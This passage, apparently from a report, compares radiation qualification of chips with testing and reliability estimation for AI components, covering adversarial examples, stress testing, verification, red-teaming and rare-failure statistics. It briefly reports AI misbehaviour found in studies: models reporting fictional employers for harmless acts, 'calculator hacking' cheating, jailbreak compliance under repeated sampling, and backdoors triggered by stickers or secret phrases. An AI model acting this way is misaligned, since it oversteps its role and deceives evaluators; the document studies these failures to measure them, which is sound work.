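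The pairwise arrays did little better than chance. Their four factors were the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change, and many failures needed particular values of all four. This is consistent with the rule of six, but the rule is useless here because covering every combination of these four factors means running all 400 tests. The rule also leaves out the question being asked. A combination that caused a failure on one question usually did not cause failures on the others, and nobody can list every question that users will ask.

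Other evidence is more encouraging. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, predicted a network's accuracy under three or four simultaneous changes from tests of one or two. If changes act independently, their effects can be multiplied. A network that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers right under three separate changes should keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right under all three. Real changes interact, so the team trained a statistical model on the results of the simpler tests. With six levels for each of three changes, the model was trained on 91 settings and used to predict the other 125. Across five tasks, four with images and one with text, the error in average accuracy was below 7%. The largest error, about 11 percentage points, was in a region where all three changes were severe.

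The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Arif and colleagues predict an average over many inputs. In Wan and Wang's data, only about one combined test in 200 failed, a rate too small to notice in a prediction that may be several points off. Yet those failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions. An engineer can therefore use simple tests to estimate how far fog or blur will reduce a detector's overall accuracy, but not to show that a particular image is safe.

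### Using the network's own slope

A network offers testers something that a chip does not. Anyone with access to its internal numbers can calculate how its output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. Adversarial perturbation uses this to construct a bad input directly. In the simplest version, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014, the tester starts from an image *x* that the network classifies correctly and computes

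*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*J*)

where *J* measures how wrong the network's answer is and ∇*J* is its slope with respect to each pixel value. Every value moves by the same small amount *ε*, up or down, whichever makes the answer worse.

A simplified network shows why this works so well. Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values and all the weights have the same size *w*. The chosen changes all push the score in one direction and shift it by *εwn*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift it by only *εw*√*n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen changes typically shift the score about 388 times as far as random ones. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's team argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same reasoning to apply.

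Their experiments supported this. A network that misread about 1% of handwritten digits misread 89.4% after each pixel's brightness changed by a quarter of the full range. Another network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a shift of about one brightness level in 255. Including such images in training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this improvement covers only the kind of attack used in training.

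Whether such inputs belong in a qualification test depends on whether someone might supply them deliberately. Weather and lens dirt are not chosen to make a particular network fail, so the panda result matters little for the ordinary service of a runway camera with no attacker, but a great deal where an attack is possible. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), an assessment method from Sandia National Laboratories, shows a T-shirt whose printed pattern prevents a person detector from finding the wearer, and reports that the available defences have had limited success. Radiation testers have no equivalent problem, since nobody directs cosmic rays at a circuit's weak points.

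### Searching a simulator for likely failures

For a system that acts over time, the worst case is a sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences in a simulator. The search program controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise, a pilot's late reaction or a pedestrian's change of direction, and learns by trial and error which ones bring the system closer to failure. It also favours probable disturbances over improbable ones. Among all sequences that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest total

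log *p*(*d*₁) + log *p*(*d*₂) + … + log *p*(*d*ₜ)

where *p*(*d*) is the probability of each disturbance. Without this term the search would tend to return absurd failures, such as a pilot who ignores every warning while both aircraft turn towards each other.

Suppose two aircraft nearly collide only if a pilot reacts late to five warnings in a row, and each late reaction has a one-in-ten chance. Random simulation would need about 100,000 runs on average to produce one near-collision. A program that scores how close the aircraft have come after each late reaction can build up the sequence one step at a time, perhaps in a few dozen tries.

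Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 with a test of a prototype of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of possible mid-air collisions. They counted a failure when two simulated aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With the same amount of computing, their search found more of these encounters than random simulation did, and the encounters it found were more probable.

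The method does not require access to the system's internals, so engineers can apply it to a complete aircraft or car. But it can combine only the disturbances that someone built into the simulator, and it ranks them by probabilities that someone supplied. A search that finds no failures may have stopped too soon. Engineers have to calculate separately how often the failures it finds would occur in service.

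### Proving that no bad input exists

Verification replaces search with proof. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. The verifier proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates the property, or runs out of time.

Most networks that engineers verify use a unit called the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a tiny network might receive a number *x* between −1 and 1 and return ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with the requirement that the output never exceed 1.5. Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, so a rough bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose to prove that the network meets the requirement. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit returns zero and the sum is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative,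 the first unit returns zero and the sum is −*x*, which is also at most 1. This proves that the network meets the requirement for every input between −1 and 1, without testing any of them.

But each unit can double the number of cases. The classic example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a table of about two gigabytes into 45 small networks, much like the collision-warning network Werner and colleagues studied. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and recommends one of five actions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each has 300 ReLU units, so there could in principle be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

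In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that avoids most of the splitting, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that the network never answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved most of the properties, sometimes after hours of computing, and found inputs that violated others.

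Verification tools have improved quickly since then. An annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), turned the ACAS Xu properties into 186 standard problems. By 2022 the best tools solved nearly all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. That year's contest also included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed only a few of the image's 150,528 values to change. The 2023 contest added small vision transformers, which are image networks related in design to language models.

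The properties that verifiers prove have not advanced as fast as the networks they can handle. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on five numbers, so the proof covers a real situation. An engineer cannot describe a runway this way in pixels, so verifiers of image networks mostly prove only that the answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of one photograph. The proof has to be repeated for other photographs of a runway.

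A correct proof about a network's mathematical function may not hold on the aircraft's computer, which rounds its numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding alone could make a network misclassify an altered image, even though a verifier had declared the network safe against such alterations. How far the published results generalize is also unclear. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 on certifying machine learning and found too little variety in their datasets and types of model. In slides for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak rate formal proof as available for some parts of autonomous systems, but limited.

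### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee that works for networks of almost any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put it in its standard form in 2019. Instead of classifying an image once, the engineer makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a large majority, a small change to the original image cannot overturn it, because the noisy copies of the changed image largely overlap with those of the original. When a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gives the winning answer, no change smaller than

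*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, *R* is 0.64.

Nobody can try all possible noise, so the engineer estimates *p* from a sample, using the same reasoning as for a beam test without upsets. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 99.993%, and the guaranteed distance is about 3.8*σ*. The certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network.

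On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the 2019 method gave the correct answer for 49% of test images with a guarantee that no change within a distance of 0.5 would alter it. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 allows one colour value in one pixel to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values in the image to change by about a third of one brightness level in 255. Making the whole picture one level brighter already exceeds this limit. The guarantee therefore covers carefully placed noise but not dusk, fog or a dirty lens, which change every pixel by far more.

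### Looking for bad behaviour in language models

Proof is of little use for a chatbot, since no formula separates good answers to a refund question from bad ones. Most published work instead uses other models to search for failures. In 2022 a team at DeepMind had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to grade the answers. The classifier marked about 3.7% of the answers, more than 18,000, as offensive. People could not have written that many questions, but the search could find only the failures that the classifier had learned to detect.

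Newer tools test whole conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to simulate the user and the environment and another to read and score the transcripts. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 leading models on 111 starting scenarios. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the act was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. The models apparently reacted more to the outline of a familiar story than to the harm in it. A tester who listed factors in advance might have varied the severity of the crime, but would probably not have thought to include a harmless act.

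Testers can also alter the wording and check that the answer stays the same. Arif and colleagues tested a network that predicted whether two questions meant the same thing, and measured the severity of a change by the number of edits, from one to five. Wan and Wang preserved the meaning of their garbled questions by leaving question words, negations, directions and numbers unchanged, and two annotators found the meaning intact in all 300 questions they checked. These precautions make failures easy to interpret, but they also limit the tests to the surface of the text. Some failures don't depend on typing errors, such as the wrong advice Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger.

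### Three assumptions from radiation testing

Radiation testers assume that they can list the factors that matter. They once overlooked the extra damage from low dose rates, but that was one factor missing from a short list. For an AI component the list has no natural end, and what it omits can matter a great deal. When Wan and Wang kept only three of their five kinds of image change and three of their five kinds of text change, the tests exposed on average about three fifths of the vulnerable questions. An attacker can even add a factor on purpose, and testers who don't know about it have no reason to try it. Sandia's assessment method describes networks trained on tampered data to misread a stop sign whenever it carries a certain sticker.

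Some researchers have tried to derive the factors from the network instead of from a list written by people. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method that covers combinations of active neurons and another that divides up a compressed internal representation of the inputs. The first requires a lot of computation for large networks. Coverage may also be the wrong goal, because studies that Wan and Wang cite found that activating more neurons does not reliably expose more defects.

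A second assumption is that harm grows steadily with stress, or else peaks where theory predicts, as damage to gate oxides does at 1 to 2 MV/cm. In the TestifAI experiments, average accuracy roughly fit this pattern, falling as changes accumulated, but results for individual inputs did not. Suppose an engineer had accepted every question that passed under all 25 pairings of the strongest image changes with the strongest text changes. Of the accepted questions, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL would have failed under some other combination, usually one with at least one weaker change. More than half of the wrongly accepted Qwen2.5-VL questions failed when the image change was at full strength and the text change was one step below full strength.

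Part of the explanation is that a stronger setting could change an input in a different way, not just by a larger amount. A question with many typing errors could have them in different words from the version with few, and a picture might become darker at one level and brighter at the next. Wan and Wang therefore treat the size of a change and its exact form as separate things to cover. The panda photograph shows the importance of form more clearly, because a faint change in the right pattern caused an error that random noise of the same strength would almost never cause.

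The remaining assumption is that a known mechanism narrows the search. Adversarial perturbation has such a mechanism, because the network's gradient gives the direction to search. For the combined changes, there is only a record of where failures cluster. The riskiest pairing for both Qwen models was blur with neighbouring-key typos, on which they failed 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases they had passed under each change alone. Nobody has explained why. The record was still useful, because tests chosen from other models' failures did nearly as well as tests chosen from the model's own earlier failures. Radiation engineers use published lists of sensitive parts in a similar way, with the same risk that the next part will be an exception.

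### Could interpretability supply the mechanisms?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its answers. If they succeed, testers might one day choose inputs for an AI component as they choose voltages for a transistor. An Anthropic study from March 2025 illustrates how this might work. The researchers traced calculations inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a group of internal signals that, by default, leads it to decline questions about people. Other signals, which respond to familiar names, suppress this default. When a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model knows few facts about the person, the model may invent an answer. The researchers could make the model decline or invent an answer by strengthening or weakening these signals.

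That is a mechanism in the radiation engineer's sense, because it identifies a variable to test. It suggests that the model should rarely invent facts about unknown names, where it declines to answer, or about famous ones, where it can answer correctly, and should do so most often for names in between. This is an inference from the study, but a tester could check it by sorting names by how often they appear in print. If the peak appeared, the same test might be worth trying on court cases like those in the Avianca brief.

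The case against is that such explanations have seldom worked so far. The same researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a leading technique for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can label. The team used these parts to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A much simpler statistical test on the raw activity did better, especially on kinds of message that were not in its training data, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders rather than against all study of a network's internals, since the simpler test also uses the internal activity. But detecting a harmful message does not explain how the model will handle it, so a tester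 still has to guess which inputs to try next.

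## Turning test results into a claim about failure rates

A search for bad inputs can show that a component fails, but an authority deciding whether to accept the component also needs to know how often it will fail. Radiation engineers estimate that rate using a few statistical rules and a physical theory. The rules apply equally well to AI components, but the theory covers only radiation, and without it a claim of high reliability takes a great deal of testing to prove.

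### When no part fails

Suppose a fraction *p* of the parts in a lot would fail a certain test. A part picked at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* parts all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who sees *n* passes and no failures wants to rule out any *p* that would make such a clean result unlikely. For a confidence level *C*, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives the number of passes needed:

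*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *C* = 90% and *p* = 10%, *n* comes to 21.9, so the engineer needs 22 parts. Hodson and colleagues use the same example, in which 22 parts without a failure demonstrate, with 90% confidence, that at least 90% of the lot would pass. The 90% confidence means that a lot with more than 10% bad parts would get through such a test less than one time in ten, not that the lot has a 90% chance of being good.

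When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence the rule simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Engineers divide the same 3 by the fluence after a beam run without upsets.

| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of parts fail | 90% | 22 |
| At most 1% of parts fail | 90% | 230 |
| At most one use in 10,000 fails | 95% | about 30,000 |
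| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 95% | about 3 billion hours |

The last row reflects the standard for airliners, where aviation authorities expect failures that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Three billion hours is over 340,000 years.

The data are still usable after a failure during the test, but supporting the same claim about the failure rate takes more testing. With one failure the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3.

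The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Thirty thousand particles in a beam count as independent trials because they hit the chip at unrelated places. Showing an image detector the same picture 30,000 times is only one trial. If a tester writes 100 versions of each of 300 questions, and the answer depends mainly on the question rather than the version, the evidence counts as closer to 300 trials than to 30,000.

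### Measuring drift instead of counting failures

A count of passes ignores how comfortably each part passed. When engineers measure a quantity that drifts with dose, they can use the measurements to support a much stronger claim from the same few parts. The usual tool is the one-sided tolerance limit,

limit = *m* + *Ks*

where *m* is the average drift in the sample, *s* is its standard deviation, and *K* is a factor from a table. *K* depends on the number of parts, the confidence level and the share of the lot that the limit should cover. For five parts, 90% confidence and 99% of the lot, it is 4.67.

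Suppose the input currents of five amplifiers rise by 37, 37, 40, 43 and 43 nanoamperes at the specified dose. The average is 40 and the standard deviation is 3, so the limit is 40 + 4.67 × 3, or about 54 nanoamperes. The engineer can be 90% confident that at least 99% of the lot will drift by no more than that. If the circuit tolerates a rise of 60, the lot passes. If the engineer instead applied the zero-failure rule to the five passes, she could claim with the same confidence only that at least 63% of the lot is good, and she would need 230 parts to pass without a failure to claim 99%.

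*K* is large because five parts give a poor estimate of the spread. An engineer who knew the true average and standard deviation could use 2.33 instead.

The saving depends on the shape of the distribution, which is hard to determine from only five parts. If five parts fail at an average of 100 krad with a standard deviation of 20 krad, and the engineer assumes a normal distribution, the limit is 100 − 4.67 × 20, or 6.6 krad. With a lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero, the limit from the same data is about 39 krad.

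Some real parts fit neither curve. Hodson and colleagues show one type of operational amplifier whose samples fall into two groups, one much more damaged than the other, and a transistor for which a few samples degraded far more than the rest. They also compare a normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar peak but much thicker tails. At the level where the normal curve predicts 1% failures, the Cauchy curve predicts 13.7%. A sample of five is hardly enough to distinguish the two, though a sample of 20 usually is. If engineers have no evidence that the distribution is well behaved, they have to go back to counting how many parts pass. A count doesn't measure margin, so 22 parts passing at 100 krad does not prove that every part would pass at 50 krad.

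Tolerance limits could apply to an AI component with a measurable error, such as the distance between a detector's box and the true edge of a runway. But the errors may well resemble those of the troublesome transistor. A detector might be within a few pixels in almost every image but occasionally mistake a motorway for the runway. An average and a standard deviation from a modest sample would not reveal these rare errors.

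### From a beam to an orbit

For single-event effects, engineers need a rate in orbit, and they get it by combining two curves. One is the cross-section *σ* at each value of LET, from the beam. The other is the flux *φ*, the number of particles of each LET that cross a square centimetre per day, from the environment model. The rate is

*R* = ∫ *σ*(*L*) *φ*(*L*) d*L*

In practice this means multiplying the two in each narrow band of LET and adding up the results. With three wide bands and invented round numbers, the calculation for a memory chip might look like this:

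| LET (MeV·cm²/mg) | Particles per cm² per day | Cross-section (cm²) | Upsets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Above 30 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The total is about one upset in 14 years, nearly all of it from the middle band. The chip is five times as sensitive to particles above that band, but they are so rare that they add little to the total.

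Ions in space arrive from every direction, so real calculations also need the length of each ion's path through the sensitive region, which engineers usually model as a thin flat slab. Hodson and colleagues expect a good prediction to come within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate in orbit. For latchup, they expect it to come within an order of magnitude. They consider rate estimates for burnout so unreliable that they recommend designers stay at safe voltages instead.

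Counting error adds further uncertainty, about 10% after 100 events and 50% after four. Some of the worst failures, such as those that force a long restart, are also the slowest to collect during a day at an accelerator, so their measured rates tend to be the least certain.

A run without any events can still give a useful bound. The limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ cm² for the Sandia memory came from about 2 × 10⁸ ions per square centimetre at an LET of 24. If one ion of that LET crosses each square centimetre every 100 days in orbit, the same exposure would take about 55 million years. A beam of 100,000 ions per square centimetre per second delivers that exposure in about half an hour.

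This acceleration makes it practical to test for very small failure rates, but converting beam results to orbit depends on the theory that ions of equal LET do equal harm. Faster ions upset the same memory at half that LET, so the bound, though correct for the ions in the beam, was wrong for some of the ions in space. The fast gamma test of bipolar parts relied on a similar assumption about dose rate.

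NASA's *Orbiter Avionics Radiation Handbook* (1999), written for the Space Shuttle, explicitly converts test results into a failure rate. It treats an exposure of 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre at 200 MeV as equivalent to two to six years of heavy ions in a typical low orbit, depending on the analysis used. If nothing fails destructively, the project may assume at least about ten years between such failures. By the zero-failure rule, even six years without a failure would support a claim of only two years between failures at 95% confidence. The larger figure therefore rests on a physical model of which failures protons can trigger. One version of that model gave a range of 10 to 100 years, and NASA chose the low end because some devices with larger features latched up less often under protons than the model predicted.

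### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

A learned component computes a fixed function, so it has no physical failure rate of its own. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues note in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) that this is why safety standards set no probability targets for software. But the inputs vary, so one can still ask how often users or the weather will produce an input on which the component fails. Researchers who asked this about ordinary software in the early 1990s reached discouraging answers.

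In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies being tested around the clock, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also examined having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. Three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would almost never fail together if their faults were independent. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Showing that a particular set of versions is independent enough takes about as much testing as showing the final reliability directly.

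Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to the same conclusion that year by a Bayesian route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, and then watches the system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

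After a system runs for a thousand hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failure. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must have believed before the test that the system had even odds of running for nearly a million, so the test adds almost nothing to the claim.

Both papers allow for less extreme targets, such as those for road safety. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To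 estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet could make the equivalent claim about injuries after 3.9 million miles without one.

Real fleets have reached or are close to the first of these distances. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reported 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025, including about 31 million in the preceding three months. At that pace it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026. Because its fleet was growing, it has probably done so already.

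The comparison remains unsettled. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The human death rate counts crashes regardless of blame, so a fair count should probably include this one. Counting one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and counting two raises it to about 580 million. Waymo's miles also come mostly from a few cities with mild weather, whereas the human rate covers icy roads and rural highways. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate used as the target is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is about 270 times the aviation figure.

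### What could serve as the beam

Software is easy to run in parallel, and a developer may well be able to afford 30,000 queries or 30 million. But running more queries is like building more spacecraft rather than using a stronger beam, because each query still counts as only one trial. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes ten million ordinary runs.

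Importance sampling is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a radiation beam. The tester draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. An input *x* that occurs with probability *P*(*x*) in use and *Q*(*x*) in the test gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a double negative in use, and the tester makes it one in two. Each failure on such a message gets the weight 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 30 of 1,000 test messages fail, all of them with double negatives, the estimated failure rate in use is 0.03 × 0.0002, or 6 in a million.

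For AI, the weight converts the results of a harsh test into a failure rate under normal conditions, as the theory of LET does for chips. But the tester needs to know *P*, and nobody has measured *P* for an AI component the way physicists have measured cosmic rays.

Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by defining the distribution themselves. They took school arithmetic problems, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were heavily concentrated on particular values. On one problem, 82% of the mistakes made by one version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The team's program began by drawing all values with equal probability, then shifted towards the values that had produced failures, and finally applied the weights. In the best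 case, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. In others, it needed less than 4 times as many. The method also separated models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one problem, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time differed in failure rate by a factor of 2.4.

Language models add a second source of chance, because they usually draw their words at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives a harmful answer to the same question. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it drew words at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74%. To measure such rates, the team altered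 the model's internal activity to make it more compliant, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

In this case the tester does know the equivalent of *P*, since the original model assigns a probability to every answer. The conversion is therefore sounder than most, but only for one question at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is weak evidence of the rate for another.

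Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such estimates work when failures are extremely rare, using tiny models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight random sources of text, such as strings of Python code, and asked how often the model would choose a given word next. They measured the true probabilities with over four billion samples per case and selected words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these words even once.

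The two methods that used importance sampling did best. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it into the tail, which also beat ordinary sampling, but by less. Wu and Hilton still see promise in the second approach, because importance sampling works only if its search finds some failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Treating the hash as random lets anyone calculate how often a chosen output should occur, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. A hidden fault triggered only by a secret phrase would be similarly hard to find by search. Their experiments covered only single words and text whose parts were statistically independent, so they did not test anything like a conversation.

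Another approach works towards the rare event in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. A program keeps the worst tenth of its prompts and generates variations that are at least as bad. After four rounds, it has reached a set of prompts with a total probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimates for 12 models, some from as few as 200 queries. The method needs a behaviour that varies by degree, such as answer length, whereas an incorrect answer about a refund has no obvious intermediate stage.

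Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts mathematically from the vocabulary of another language model, and warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. The probabilities changed substantially when they replaced that model with a different one, as one should expect if each distribution of inputs has its own failure rate. A rate quoted without its input distribution is therefore incomplete, just as a cross-section is without its LET.

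### Forecasting beyond the test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that the test had not produced, whereas importance sampling is used to find failures and measure them. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a harmful output, even when it was far too small to show up in a few attempts. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

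The growth followed a simple pattern. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The probability should then be about 10⁻² for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and about 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous of 100,000. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern but does not guarantee it.

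Most of the tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The team used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Overestimating the risk is the better error for a safety test. For multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, the predicted probabilities were off by only 0.05 on average.

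These forecasts used only the ten highest values in each test, so another sample of queries could have given a noticeably different line. The test queries and the "deployment" queries also came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users ask different things.

OpenAI has compared failure rates predicted before release with those observed afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write it instead. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and, after the release, counted them again in real traffic. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. Hodson and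 colleagues expect the same accuracy from a good upset prediction.

The resemblance has limits. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Overall, the method was no more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though it did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

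The team then separated the error by source. Most of the largest misses came from differences between the simulated and real surroundings, especially in the tools the model could use. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and if the simulation had matched the real surroundings perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5. This suggests that when one version of a chatbot replaces another, what earlier users asked is a fair guide to what later users will ask. The result is weaker evidence for a new product, which has no earlier users. The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

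### If the inputs in use are different

Every figure above, from 22 parts to a forecast for 90,000 queries, describes the population the tester sampled. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers one in five questions about bereavement fares wrongly and everything else correctly. If such questions make up one in 10,000 test messages, the failure rate is 2 in 100,000. If they make up one in 100 messages after a disaster, it is 2 in 1,000. The chatbot has not changed, and more testing on the old mix would not have revealed the higher rate.

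One remedy is to measure failure separately for each kind of input. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides a classifier's inputs into small cells, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and weights the results by how often each cell occurs in use. The orbital rate calculation does the same with bands of LET. If the use changes, only the weights need updating, just as a satellite moved to a new orbit needs a new spectrum but not a new beam test. But an image takes many numbers to describe, whereas LET is a single number, so dividing images finely enough for reliable estimates produces too many cells to test.

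A further allowance covers inputs that fall outside the ODD altogether. If *q* is the share of such inputs, and the engineer assumes that the component fails on every one, the overall failure probability is at most

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*

where *p* is the limit shown by testing inside the ODD. Kläs and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for German stop signs that may miss at most 0.2% of them. If the car never leaves Germany and the signs never change, the test has to show a miss rate of at most 0.2%. With 99.99% confidence and 100,000 test images, that permits fewer than 149 misses. But cars cross into France and authorities redesign signs. If 0.05% of the signs are out of scope, the test has to show about 0.15%.

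The allowance is small there because the target is loose. For a target of one failure in a million, *q* would have to be below one in a million, and no number of tests inside the ODD could compensate for a higher *q*. Kläs and colleagues accept that *q* usually cannot come from statistics alone and depends partly on expert judgement. A failure-rate claim this strict for a chatbot would therefore need someone to vouch that fewer than one message in a million will be of a kind nobody considered, and probably no one could.

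### What conservative Bayesian methods add

Littlewood and Strigini showed that any strong claim must depend heavily on prior belief, which makes it tempting to choose a convenient prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, guards against this. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure probability is below some value, and then finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

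Suppose the assessor believes with probability *θ* that the failure probability is at most *e*, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value *p*. In the worst case, a good component sits exactly at *e* and a bad one only just above *p*, where it is hardest to catch. After *n* trials without failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

*θ*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

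With *θ* = 90%, *e* = 10⁻⁵ and *p* = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 failure-free trials give a confidence of about 96%. The zero-failure rule requires 30,000 to reach 95%. With a weaker prior of *θ* = 50%, reaching 95% takes almost 33,000 trials, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires.
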